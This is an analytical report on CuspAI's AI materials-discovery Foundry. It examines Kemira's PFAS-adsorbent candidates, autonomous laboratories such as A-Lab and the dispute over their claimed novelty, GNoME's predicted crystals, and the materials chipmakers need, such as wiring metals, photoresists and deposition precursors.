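| 20 July 2026 | CuspAI, launch announcement | "Screen a search space" | 20 "validated novel candidates" |
| 20 July 2026 | Kleiner Perkins, on its investment in CuspAI | "Narrowed the field" | 20 "candidate designs" |
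| Undated | Sampo Lahtinen, Kemira's head of research, on CuspAI's site | "Screening vast molecular spaces" | "Viable candidates" |

The validation was almost certainly done by computer. The partners said at the start that they would focus first on *in silico* work, which Water Online (2025) explains as digital development of molecules and formulations. The May release describes a discovery phase that produced designs and property data, but mentions no sample or laboratory measurement. Kemira's half-year report described the project as being at the start of testing only three days before CuspAI called the candidates validated.

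Kemira's language was sometimes at least as strong as CuspAI's. The May release has "breakthrough" in its title and describes the project as the first commercial use of generative AI "end-to-end" for PFAS materials, with unprecedented speed and scale. Lahtinen also used the word "screening". Unlike CuspAI, however, Kemira consistently described testing as still to come.

In October 2026, BusinessGreen's *How Kemira is harnessing AI to help remove 'forever chemicals'* (2026) still introduced the work as a search for structures that could tackle PFAS. None of these statements reports that anyone has made a candidate or mentions a scientific paper, patent or sale. Kemira could have unannounced samples in its laboratories. Patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months, so an application filed in late 2025 would not become public until mid-2027.

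Computer predictions for this kind of material are very uncertain. As with gas uptake, an error of 100 meV in the binding energy changes *K* about 50-fold. The waterworks that expected to use 100 kilograms of adsorbent a day might need as little as 2 kilograms or as much as 5 tonnes. PFAS also have to displace the water already in the pores, so a calculation on an empty framework can make a poor adsorbent look excellent. The companies have not said which models they used or whether their calculations included water.

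Kemira has seen the designs, and its actions are some evidence that it finds them promising. It moved the project to the next phase, and in May the partners were planning further programmes on other classes of materials. Kemira cut more than 130 jobs in the second quarter of 2026 to save money, so it had a reason to drop weak projects. Still, it made these decisions before any reported test, and neither company has disclosed what the work costs.

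### What would show a real speed-up

The companies have not said which earlier work took years. SiliconANGLE's *CuspAI raises $100M to build AI ‘search engine’ to transform materials science* (2025) reports that CuspAI's founders claimed in September 2025 that their platform could find candidates up to ten times faster than traditional methods. At ten times faster, a six-month project would previously have taken five years, whereas the partners' original comparison with a decade implies a twentyfold speedup. A useful baseline would be a past Kemira project that had a similar target, started from the same point and also ended with a shortlist of untested designs.

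Other PFAS projects don't provide that baseline. Linköping University's *Tailor-made thin materials to remove PFAS from water* (October 2026) announced a grant of 32 million Swedish kronor over five years for Johanna Rosén and her colleagues to find thin materials that remove PFAS, also using AI. The team may produce its first shortlist well before the funding ends.

A faster search also shortens only one part of product development. Suppose Kemira would normally spend three years on the search, four on making and testing samples, and three on scaling up production. Cutting the search to six months would reduce the total from 10 years to 7.5, which is a valuable saving but only a quarter of the total time.

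Kemira could also publish a hit rate. For example, if chemists tried to make all twenty candidates, they might obtain the intended crystal for ten, find that four of those survive in water, and find that one of the four outperforms carbon, which would be a hit rate of 5%. To show what AI added, Kemira would need to compare this with the hit rate of designs that its own chemists chose without MIRA. Twenty candidates are too few to measure the rate precisely. Even if all of them failed, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

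Finally, the material must be tested against fresh activated carbon in the same water, containing the usual organic matter and a few parts per trillion of PFAS. The tests should measure how many litres of water each gram treats before PFAS break through, how much metal leaks from the framework, and how well the material works after repeated cleaning.

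## A*STAR and the laboratories that make the materials

A chemist has to make Kemira's MOFs before any of those tests can begin. A*STAR, the Singaporean research agency, has an autonomous laboratory for this kind of material. The launch announcement singled out the agency's partnership with CuspAI as a Foundry project already under way.

### The partnership with A*STAR

The five-year partnership will include several programmes, according to A*STAR. CuspAI supplies designs from its platform. A*STAR's Institute of Materials Research and Engineering (IMRE) supplies materials scientists and the autonomous MOF laboratory, which A*STAR calls the first fully autonomous one in Southeast Asia. Start-ups and multinational companies will set the problems. Work begins with semiconductors, carbon capture and advanced electronics. The partners plan to extend it to alloys and ceramics for extreme environments,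 and to acoustic and photonic materials.

Neither partner has disclosed the budget, who will own new materials or how much laboratory time CuspAI will get, and A*STAR has not listed the laboratory's equipment. A*STAR announced that the first discovery project has begun, but also that several projects in semiconductors, carbon capture and battery materials are under way. Some of these may be A*STAR's own work. Neither partner has published a result from any of the projects.

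Edwards said designs for CuspAI's industrial partners could now reach synthesis and testing "within months, not years". None of the organisations has said that A*STAR is making Kemira's MOFs, though they would be an obvious first batch.

A MOF laboratory suits carbon capture but can do little for chips, which need thin films. A*STAR plans to work on these with another Foundry member, the Danish company ATLANT 3D, whose machines deposit material in layers about an atom thick. In June 2026 the company, IMRE and Singapore's national 3D-printing programme signed a memorandum of understanding to set up a development centre in Singapore, according to ATLANT 3D (2026). The partners want the centre to make many samples quickly for chip packaging and for chips that carry signals as light. The memorandum gives no opening date for the centre, and CuspAI did not sign it.

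IMRE also has experience with automation outside MOFs. It is part of A*STAR's Accelerated Catalyst Development Platform, which uses automated workstations and machine learning to find and improve catalysts for electrochemical reactions, according to A*STAR Research's *robot computer synergy propels a sustainable future*.

In October 2026 Singapore's government announced a much larger investment, S$150 million for an A*STAR platform called MARVEL-AI. Its robots and AI models will work on metal alloys, polymers and other organic materials, ceramics, and composites, as Cher (2026) reported in *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI-driven materials discovery*. For example, the platform could make 75 polymer samples in 24 hours, about 25 times as many as human researchers, and screen and test up to 470 alloys a day, more than 400 times the usual number. These multiples imply that people make about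 three polymer samples or test about one alloy a day, so the comparison is with manual work, not with other automated laboratories.

Loh Xian Jun heads both IMRE and MARVEL-AI, which could help CuspAI get access to the new equipment. But MARVEL-AI has its own models that make predictions and learn from each experiment, which is much of what MIRA is supposed to do. MARVEL-AI also aims to take materials through to industrial use, according to Subhani (2026) in *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI*. If it succeeds, A*STAR may need CuspAI less.

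### What the other laboratories bring

Besides its robots, Shijing Sun's team at the University of Cambridge contributes expertise in making and measuring many samples quickly. Sun has a separate grant from the Alchemy Frontier Fund for a project with Aron Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer. According to the University of Cambridge, they plan to generate materials with AI, test them in the laboratory and use the results to improve the model. This is the most direct test announced so far of the kind of method CuspAI uses. Academics would normally publish their failures as well as their successes, at least in summary.

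The Henry Royce Institute gives Britain's materials scientists access to equipment at several universities. Cambridge is one of its founding partners, so the separate entries for Royce and Cambridge on CuspAI's partner list may partly refer to the same laboratories. The institute links its membership in the Foundry to its Materials 4.0 Framework, a plan for using AI, automation and shared data throughout materials research. It has not reserved any particular instrument for the Foundry.

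Imec could offer a research line where engineers can try new materials under realistic chipmaking conditions, which few universities have. In its statement on CuspAI's site, Imec doesn't specify which equipment the Foundry could use. Ireland's Tyndall National Institute also makes and tests electronic devices, but it doesn't commit any equipment in its statement. Michael Nolan, who gave the statement, leads a group that models materials by computer, so Tyndall's work for the Foundry may start with simulation.

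The specialist companies could take on narrower tasks. The German company hte tests many catalysts in parallel, and VSParticle in the Netherlands builds machines that produce nanoparticles and print them as thin layers. Both would be useful for a catalyst project. The launch announcement, which North American Clean Energy reproduced, lists them as laboratories but doesn't specify what they will do or how much, if anything, they will charge.

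### One loop of an autonomous laboratory

An autonomous laboratory chooses its next experiment from the results of the last one. The best-documented example for solid materials is A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. CuspAI's adviser Kristin Persson co-created A-Lab. It makes inorganic powders, so a MOF laboratory would use different equipment but follow the same loop of steps.

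A-Lab starts with recipes from software trained on 33,343 procedures in scientific papers. For each target material, the software finds the most similar materials that chemists have already made and uses their ingredients to produce up to five recipes. A second model predicts the furnace temperature for each recipe. The software then averages the temperatures for each target so that one furnace can heat all the samples together.

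*Robotic synthesis* comes next. A machine weighs the powders into a vial and mixes them for nine minutes with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls. It transfers the slurry to a heat-resistant cup to dry, and a robotic arm loads the cup into one of four furnaces, which hold eight cups each. The furnace warms slowly to 300 °C to give ingredients that evaporate easily time to react, then heats faster to the chosen temperature and holds it for four hours. After the sample cools, the robots grind it to a fine powder and spread it flat for the *X-ray measurement*, which takes eight minutes.

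X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal only at certain angles, because the waves from successive layers of atoms must arrive in step. The condition is

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers. In table salt, one set of layers is 2.82 ångströms apart. With the common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, *θ* is 15.8 degrees, and the reflected beam leaves at twice that angle, 31.7 degrees, from the original direction. Each crystal has many sets of layers and therefore a characteristic pattern of peaks.

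*Identification* means working out which crystals produced the pattern. Nobody has measured a pattern for a material that exists only in a computer, so A-Lab calculates one from the predicted structure. If DFT made the salt crystal 1% too large, the calculated peak would be off by about 0.3 degrees, enough to confuse the comparison with the measured pattern, so A-Lab corrects the predicted size first. It trains a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of related crystals from the ICSD, with the effects of flaws such as strain and impurities included. It then runs 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random. If 83 of them pick the same crystal, it reports that answer with 83% confidence. Another program fits a calculated pattern to the measured one and estimates how much of each crystal the powder contains.

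If the target makes up more than half of the powder, A-Lab counts the synthesis as a success. Otherwise, it repeats the recipe 300 °C cooler to see which compounds form before the final product, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C. Solids usually react two at a time, so the software records each reaction between a pair of compounds and looks for ingredients that avoid the unhelpful reactions.

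The first recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, produced two stable phosphates as intermediates. Turning these into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, leaving little energy to drive the reaction. The software found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom for the last step, and the yield of the target rose by about 70%.

A-Lab recorded 88 such reactions between pairs in its first run. When a new recipe produced the same intermediate compounds as an earlier one, the software could skip the remaining tests because their outcome was already known. This reduced the number of recipes to test by up to 80% for some targets. People still refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and fixed faults. The laboratory tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day.

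### Why predicted materials fail to form

A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets in that run. Four results were inconclusive, and the other 17 targets did not form. Only 30% of the individual recipes worked, so a material may need several attempts before it forms. The table lists the reasons Szymanski and colleagues gave for the 17 failures.

| Cause | Targets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 | At least one step released too little energy to finish in the time available |
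| Errors in the predicted stability | 3 | DFT probably made the target look more stable than it is |
| Evaporation | 1 | An ingredient escaped from the sample as it heated |
| Glass formation | 1 | The sample melted and did not crystallise |
| Metastable target | 1 | More stable compounds formed instead |

DFT can show that a crystal would be stable, but not how to make it. For 13 of the 17 failed targets, the problem was the synthesis, so a better stability calculation would not have helped. The researchers made two more targets by grinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Robots limited to the original routine would have recorded both as failures. If CuspAI fed such results back to MIRA as evidence against the materials themselves, the model would learn to avoid good candidates.

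The 63% success rate is also a poor guide to what CuspAI should expect. The Berkeley team began with 432 predicted compounds, kept the 146 that should survive in air, and chose 57 for which it could easily get ingredients. It considered only compounds within 10 meV per atom of the hull. A generator that proposes crystals 100 meV per atom above the hull, as MatterGen's standard test allowed, would give a laboratory much harder targets. MOFs pose other problems, such as collapsing when a chemist removes the solvent from their pores.

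### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

The A-Lab paper appeared in *Nature* on 29 November 2023, together with Google DeepMind's *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). The DeepMind paper reported that a system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures.

GNoME modified known crystals, mostly by swapping elements, to produce more than a billion candidates. A neural network predicted their energies, DFT checked the most promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

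The 2.2 million structures were stable compared with materials already in the databases, but many were less stable than other GNoME structures made of the same elements. Removing those left 381,000, which raised the number of crystals predicted to be stable from 48,000 to 421,000. Later searches could displace some of these by finding more stable structures. The researchers also recalculated a sample with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the two- and three-element compounds were still predicted to be stable.

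Other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, about 0.2% of the total. This isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest. The matches show that GNoME could predict crystals that chemists went on to make. They are weaker evidence about the other structures, since chemists tend to choose compounds they expect to be able to make. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, still illustrated the field's central difficulty by contrasting millions of predictions with several hundred materials made.

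Critics have also questioned how many of the structures were distinct. *Duplicate Dilemma*, by Johnson, Bruno and colleagues at CCDC, notes that *Chemical & Engineering News* reported in December 2025 on problems researchers had found with the structures. The paper defends CCDC's own database, in which one analysis had found 8,343 near-duplicates. Duplicates in a list of new predictions only inflate the total, whereas a repeat measurement in a database of experiments is a useful check on the first one.

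### The dispute over A-Lab

The A-Lab team originally reported making 41 of 58 target materials and presented them as new. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. A-Lab therefore did not test GNoME's own discoveries, although later writers often say it did.

Chemists at Princeton University and University College London challenged both the identifications and the novelty of the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were disordered.

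In a disordered crystal, two similar elements share a set of positions at random, and heat favours this arrangement. If equal numbers of two elements mix randomly, the disorder lowers the free energy by

*kT* ln 2

for each shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. If a fifth of the atoms in a crystal sit in such positions, the gain averages 15 meV per atom, more than the 10 meV margin that A-Lab allowed its targets. A calculation at absolute zero ignores this effect, so it can predict an ordered compound where a furnace will produce a disordered one.

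X-rays often cannot distinguish elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as iron (26) and chromium (24), because these elements scatter them almost equally. One A-Lab compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, is the known mineral-like oxide ZnCr₂O₄ with a quarter of its chromium replaced by iron. If the iron is distributed at random, most chemists would call the compound a variation on a known material. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, published in July 2025, compared the geometry of A-Lab's products with that of structures in the ICSD. Within seconds, the software found the match between Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and ZnCr₂O₄, along with two products whose exact compositions were already in the database.

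The Berkeley team corrected its paper in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had meant the materials were new to A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because its data had been in the software's training set by mistake. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes, and outside reviewers checked that analysis.

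The correction concedes the point about novelty but defends most of the identifications. However, the revised paper also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the new total doesn't refute the critics' main finding. A-Lab showed that a robotic laboratory can choose recipes and make many requested compounds with little help, but not that it had discovered 36 materials. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still gives the original figures of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

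The Foundry's easiest safeguard is to search the ICSD for disordered structures related to a candidate before a lab tries to make it. CuspAI has the database and could automate the search. Whether a material is new will matter to a patent examiner, even if a manufacturer may not care as long as it works.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent autonomous laboratories have mostly widened the range of materials and tests that robots can handle. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* (Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle, 2025) describes MINERVA, a system in Berlin that made, purified and measured seven materials from five classes, including metals, silica and a MOF. Nanoparticles and MOFs come out of the reaction mixed with solvent and leftover ingredients, so they need to be purified, a step that many automated systems leave to a person.

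*AURORA*, also from 2025, describes a platform that takes materials from synthesis to a finished device. A liquid-handling robot prepares *halide perovskites*, crystals that absorb light well, and another unit tests them in solar cells. A company can learn more from such a test than from an X-ray pattern, because a pure crystal may still make a poor solar cell.

MOFs are still slow to make. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (July 2026) describes a platform that heats the dissolved ingredients in sealed vials, typically for tens of hours. Each sample takes about two days in total. The platform can process tens of samples at once, so its software has to schedule the robot arm and heaters to keep vials from waiting. Most of the measurements happen elsewhere, on semi-automated instruments that take up to 16 samples at a time. A laboratory described as autonomous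 can therefore still need people to carry samples between machines. A*STAR has not said how its own MOF laboratory measures samples.

Robots can also reveal details that written recipes omit. In September 2026, *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* reported on ZIF-8, a common MOF that forms when two solutions mix. The speed at which the machine dispensed the solution reproducibly changed the size of the particles. Chemists often describe this step only with words such as "slowly", so two laboratories can follow the same recipe and get different powders.

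Most autonomous laboratories still finish and measure one experiment before choosing the next, according to *Predictive Synthesis of MOFs and COFs* (October 2026). The paper proposes measuring a MOF as it grows and comparing the results with a running simulation, so that the software can change the conditions before the reaction ends. This could avoid many two-day failures, but the control software would need a fast, direct connection to the instruments.

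### Many laboratories or one

CuspAI's launch announcement contrasts the Foundry with the physical limits of "a single, isolated laboratory". The strongest argument for a network is that it can work with a wider range of materials. A-Lab handles oxides and similar powders that are stable in air. It could not make a MOF in solvent, deposit a film on a silicon wafer or test a tyre compound, which each need different machines and specialists. Covering several classes of material in one programme can be expensive. Singapore's S$150 million for MARVEL-AI is roughly a quarter of CuspAI's $450 million funding round, and it doesn't buy a chipmaking line like imec's.

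A network's main weakness is the time between experiments. Suppose a laboratory needs three days to make and measure a batch of 16 MOFs. If CuspAI owned the laboratory and started each batch as soon as the last one ended, the laboratory would complete about 60 rounds in six months. If it belonged to a partner whose queue added two weeks, and shipping added three days, it would complete nine. CuspAI could still test the same 960 samples by sending about 107 in each batch, but it would have to choose all 107 before seeing any of their results. Large, infrequent batches waste some of the advantage of active learning, because the system gains most from the early rounds, when its predictions are worst.

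Results from different laboratories are also harder to combine. If one laboratory's instrument reads gas uptake 10% too high, and MIRA sends it all the candidates that contain zinc, the model will learn a false link between zinc and higher uptake. The usual remedy is to send the same reference samples to every laboratory and correct for the differences, which uses some of the capacity the network was supposed to add. A-Lab could reuse its record of 88 reactions because the same robots and furnaces produced every result.

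Software is another obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence Paradigms for Next-Generation Metal–Organic Framework Research*, a 2025 review, reports that each research group has its own procedures and that robots from different makers often cannot run the same control system. It cites the chemist Andrew Cooper, who considers specialised expertise a bigger barrier to automation than money. For MIRA to send work to 15 laboratories, someone has to translate its recipes into each laboratory's commands and convert the results back into a common format, including details such as dispensing speed. CuspAI has not published such a format or said how many of the laboratories are connected to MIRA.

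The network's laboratories can check each other's results, a scientific advantage that no single laboratory has. *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks* (January 2026) found that many MOFs are reported once and never appear in the literature again, so nobody knows how reliably their recipes work. It recommends that automated laboratories make several independent samples of any material that looks interesting. The Foundry could go further and have A*STAR and Cambridge make the same MOF separately. A recipe that works with different robots, chemicals and staff is much more likely to work in a factory.

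Some competitors own their laboratories, including Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, an American start-up co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-wrote both the GNoME and A-Lab papers. These companies can choose experiments at short notice and record every failure in the same way, but they have to pay for each new type of equipment and keep it in use. This approach makes most sense when one set of machines can serve most customers. ChemLex, a Chinese company that makes drug molecules, opened an automated laboratory in Singapore that runs day and night, according to The Star's *ChemLex unveils AI self-driving discovery lab* (2025). Drug chemists mostly work with molecules in solution, whereas the Foundry's members want materials for products as different as water filters and memory chips.

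CuspAI may be moving towards a mixture of the two models. Edwards said much of the $450 million would support laboratories with Foundry partners in Cambridge, Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Business Times' *Bezos, others invest in Temasek-backed AI startup to discover new materials* (2026). The obvious partners are the University of Cambridge and, in Singapore, A*STAR. None of the 15 listed laboratories is based in the Bay Area, though Applied Materials and Lam Research are. If the money buys CuspAI reserved time on a few well-equipped platforms, it could run fast experimental loops there and send only the best candidates to specialists such as imec. If CuspAI has to wait in each partner's ordinary queue, Lila and Periodic Labs will be able to learn from their experiments much faster than it can.

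## Chip companies and the materials they need

CuspAI began with carbon capture and water purification. It turned towards chips in the year before the launch because the companies that supply chip factories kept asking for help, according to The Star's *British AI startup targets new materials* (2026). Edwards said chipmakers and their suppliers were "frantically searching for new materials". Not counting Nvidia, which supplies the Foundry's computing, 14 of the 31 founding partners make or design chips, or sell the machines and chemicals that chip factories use.

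The only goal Edwards has publicly named for chip materials is to reduce or eliminate the use of rare metals with supply risks, such as ruthenium and iridium. TNW also reported this goal, but it isn't in the launch announcement. The semiconductor with a target bandgap described in the announcement is only an example of what a member could ask for. A*STAR has semiconductor projects under way but has not named the materials.

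### Members along the supply chain

A new chip material has to suit the chemical company that makes it, the machine that applies it and the factory that runs the machine. The Foundry has members at all three stages. The table shows what each member could contribute, based on its normal business, not what it has promised.

| Group | Members | What they could supply or test |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment makers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Machines that deposit, etch and clean thin films, and trials on full-size wafers |
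| | Hitachi High-Tech | Electron microscopes that measure the finest features on a wafer |
| | ASMPT | Tests of the materials that join finished chips to each other and to circuit boards |
| Chipmakers | Samsung, Kioxia | Test chips and, later, production lines |
| | VisionPower | A factory in Singapore for less advanced chips, due to start production in 2027 |
| Chip designer | AMD | Performance requirements, but no factory |
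| Suppliers of materials | JSR, Fujifilm, Qnity | Light-sensitive coatings, and polishing materials from Fujifilm and Qnity |
| | Resonac | Packaging and polishing materials |
| | Merck | Chemicals for depositing films, if this is the German company |

The Korean news outlet Edaily grouped Merck with 3M as a global materials company, which suggests the German one.

Samsung and Kioxia matter most for testing because they run advanced factories. TSMC, Intel, Micron and SK Hynix are not founding members. AMD could specify a better material but would have to persuade TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of its processors, to use it. VisionPower's factory will make chips with much larger features, so it will have little need for the replacement wiring metals discussed below.

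### What the companies expect

The equipment makers mostly expect to help move new materials from discovery to manufacturing. Applied Materials hopes that combining CuspAI's AI with its own process knowledge will greatly shorten the path from a concept to a viable material. Lam Research described its role as linking scientific breakthroughs to working chips.

CuspAI's site has no statement from ASMPT, but the company published its own. ASMPT (2026) wrote that AI can quickly find new possibilities, while experienced engineers have to judge which ones matter and how to use them in manufacturing. This is more cautious than CuspAI's description of an agent that runs the whole cycle.

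Tokyo Electron made the boldest of the statements, that the Foundry could disrupt the industry's business model, but didn't explain it. Today a toolmaker, a chemical supplier and a chipmaker often spend years adjusting a material and a machine to each other. If CuspAI designed materials for a particular machine from the start, some of that work, and the income from it, could move to CuspAI. TNW read the remark as a sign that Tokyo Electron expected difficulties, though the company also said it was pleased to collaborate.

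Among the chipmakers, only Kioxia commented. It hopes for new memory materials but didn't say which part of a memory chip it wants to improve. The material suppliers were no more specific. Fujifilm wants to help shape a new way of doing materials research, Resonac wants to explore what AI can do for sustainable materials, and Qnity said progress in electronics depends on how fast companies can develop new materials.

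Samsung and AMD, which have both invested in CuspAI, had no statement on CuspAI's site in August 2026, and neither appears to have published one elsewhere. Six weeks before the launch, AMD announced a collaboration with Imperial College London, where CuspAI's Aron Walsh works. According to AMD (2026), the collaboration covers materials discovery among many other fields, including climate modelling and neuroscience. AMD also offers companies backed by its venture arm access to its AI chips and help tuning their software. It may therefore be more useful to CuspAI as a second source of computing than as a place to test materials.

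Samsung is also joining EPIC, Applied Materials' new research centre in Silicon Valley, for joint work on materials and processes for chips several generations ahead, according to I-Connect007's *Applied Materials Adds Samsung Electronics to $5B EPIC R&D Center*. CuspAI has no announced role there.

Commercial secrecy probably explains some of this silence. Geetika Gupta, a senior director at Nvidia, told Bloomberg that companies treat much of their materials knowledge as a "secret sauce". She expects Nvidia to work on new materials mostly in projects with CuspAI and one other company, as The Star reported.

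### Copper wires that are too thin

Ruthenium is useful in chips because copper works poorly in very narrow wires. To make a copper wire, a manufacturer cuts a trench in an insulating layer, adds two coatings, and fills the rest with copper. The first coating, the barrier, stops copper atoms from drifting into the insulator, and the second, the liner, helps the copper stick. As wires shrink, the coatings leave too little room for the copper to fill the trench without gaps and keep its resistance low, as TechPowerUp explains.

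A wire's resistance is

*R* = *ρL*/*A*,

where *L* is its length, *A* is the cross-section of the metal and *ρ* is the metal's resistivity. In a thick wire, *ρ* is constant. In a thin one it rises, because electrons keep hitting the sides of the wire and the boundaries between crystal grains. A rough approximation is

*ρ* = *ρ*₀(1 + *λ*/*w*),

where *ρ*₀ is the resistivity of a large piece of the metal, *w* is the width of the wire and *λ* is the average distance an electron travels in a large piece before something deflects it. Copper has a very low *ρ*₀ but a long *λ*, about 40 nanometres, so it loses its advantage as wires get thinner.

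The table applies this formula to two trenches, each twice as deep as it is wide. The copper needs a 1-nanometre barrier and a 2-nanometre liner, and the other metals are assumed to need neither. Real values also depend on surface roughness and grain size.

| Metal | *ρ*₀ (microohm-centimetres) | *λ* (nm) | Resistance in a 30 nm trench (ohms per micrometre) | Resistance in a 15 nm trench (ohms per micrometre) |
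|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.7 | 40 | 33 | 380 |
| Ruthenium | 7.8 | 6.6 | 53 | 250 |
| Molybdenum | 5.3 | 11.2 | 40 | 210 |
| Iridium | 5.2 | 7.1 | 36 | 170 |

Halving the width and depth of a copper wire raises its resistance more than elevenfold here, though the smaller cross-section alone would raise it only fourfold. Copper is the best of the four metals in the wider trench and the worst in the narrower one. Higher resistance slows signals and wastes power as heat. An advanced chip has billions of connections that have to stay reliable despite the heat, as Nenni (2025) noted in *Podcast EP300*, an interview with Lam's head of metal deposition.

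Manufacturers can also keep the copper and make the liner thinner. In 2024 Applied Materials introduced a liner of ruthenium and cobalt that is 2 nanometres thick, a third thinner than before. In the 15-nanometre trench, this would leave room for 9 nanometres of copper instead of 7. The company said the liner reduced resistance by up to 25% and was the first use of ruthenium in high-volume chip production (Chen and Hsiao, *Applied Materials unveils material breakthroughs for chip miniaturization and energy-efficient computing*).

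CuspAI therefore wants to reduce the use of ruthenium, which another founding member has only recently brought into chip factories. The amounts are small. A 2-nanometre film of pure ruthenium covering a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 1.8 milligrams, so a million such films would contain 1.8 kilograms. Even if waste and extra layers meant manufacturers used 100 times as much, that would be less than 1% of the roughly 30 tonnes the world produces each year. Supply is the larger risk. Most ruthenium and iridium comes from South Africa as a by-product of platinum mining, so producers cannot easily raise output when demand grows. Neither report specifies where in chipmaking CuspAI hopes to replace iridium. Iridium's best-known use in electronics is in the light-emitting compounds of OLED displays, the speciality of another member, Universal Display Corporation.

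Molybdenum is an obvious alternative to ruthenium for wiring because it is far more plentiful and Lam already sells machines that deposit it. To be useful, MIRA would have to find something better than molybdenum, perhaps an ordered compound of two or three common metals.

Computers are well suited to part of that search. The product of *ρ*₀ and *λ* largely determines how a metal behaves in very thin wires, and researchers can calculate it with DFT without simulating collisions. Interatomic potentials such as UMA can't calculate it because they don't model electrons. They could still help check whether a compound is stable and how strongly it sticks to the insulator. But if a compound works only when its elements are in exact proportions, the deposition machine has to maintain those proportions across the whole wafer, because a slight excess of either element scatters electrons.

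### Light-sensitive coatings without PFAS

Chipmakers use light to draw the outlines of wires and transistors in a coating called a *photoresist*. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. In the usual kind of resist, the light breaks down a compound, which releases a strong acid. When the factory bakes the wafer, each acid molecule sets off many reactions that make the surrounding polymer soluble, and a liquid then washes away the exposed areas.

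The acid usually contains carbon atoms bonded to fluorine, which makes it a PFAS under the broadest definitions. Fluorine pulls electrons towards itself, so the acid gives up its hydrogen ion easily, which makes it very strong. A replacement needs similar strength without the fluorine, and it must not spread far during baking, because that would blur the pattern.

It also has to work with very little light. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons reach each square nanometre. If the resist absorbs 15% of them, a round hole 16 nanometres across receives about 600 photons. This number typically varies at random by about 24 (√600), or 4%. Among a hundred billion holes, roughly ten would receive at least 25% fewer photons than average, and some might not open properly. A weaker acid would need more light to produce the same reactions, so a machine that costs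 more than $200 million would process fewer wafers per hour.

CuspAI's models could propose fluorine-free acids and estimate their strength, since the molecules are fairly small. Predicting how a whole resist responds to extreme ultraviolet light is much harder. The photons knock electrons loose, which travel through the film and trigger further reactions. A potential that doesn't represent electrons cannot model this process. JSR's subsidiary Inpria also makes an acid-free alternative, using tin compounds that harden directly in the light.

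PFAS-free resists would be a natural joint project for JSR, Fujifilm and Tokyo Electron, whose machines coat wafers with resist and develop the patterns. But neither CuspAI nor any member has named such resists as a Foundry project. The only PFAS work they have announced is Kemira's search for ways to remove these chemicals from water.

### Chemicals for building films one layer at a time

Some films in a chip are only a few nanometres thick and must evenly coat the inside of deep, narrow holes. Manufacturers build them by *atomic layer deposition*. To make aluminium oxide, a machine lets in trimethylaluminium vapour, whose molecules react with the surface until no reactive sites remain. The machine pumps out the excess and lets in water vapour, which turns the attached molecules into oxide and creates new reactive sites. Each cycle adds about 0.1 nanometres, so a 2-nanometre film takes about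 20 cycles.

The starting chemical, or *precursor*, has to meet conflicting requirements. It must evaporate without breaking down and react quickly with the surface but not with itself. Its unwanted parts must then leave as gas. If a precursor breaks down too early, it can clog the top of a hole before the bottom is coated. This is a particular concern in memory chips, where Kioxia and Samsung stack cells around holes that can be more than 50 times as deep as they are wide.

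Better precursors could also help with ruthenium. A metal that looks excellent for wiring can't be used if no chemical can deliver it cleanly to the bottom of a trench, so MIRA would need to design both the film and the molecule that deposits it together.

The Cambridge Structural Database could give CuspAI an advantage here, because it contains many metal-organic molecules similar to known precursors. But a crystal structure doesn't record how easily a compound evaporates or when it breaks down. Calculations can estimate the energy barrier to breakdown, but at 300 °C an error of only 100 meV in the barrier changes the predicted rate nearly eightfold. The surface reaction is also awkward for UMA, which uses different DFT settings for molecules and for inorganic solids.

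No member has announced a Foundry project to design precursors. Such work could be useful sooner than a new wiring metal, however, because a better precursor for a film that chipmakers already use wouldn't require them to accept a new material in the finished chip.

### From a good candidate to a production line

Applied Materials says it typically takes 10 to 15 years to bring a technology from research to high-volume manufacturing. A material found in July 2026 would therefore come much too late to relieve that summer's shortage of memory chips. Several requirements cause the delay, and a laboratory sample shows little about most of them.

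*Purity* is the most obvious requirement. Berkeley's A-Lab counted a synthesis as successful if the target made up more than half of the powder. Chipmakers typically worry when a square centimetre of silicon carries more than about ten billion atoms of a stray metal such as iron, or one for every 68,000 silicon atoms on the surface. A supplier needs to reach such levels in every batch and have instruments sensitive enough to prove it.

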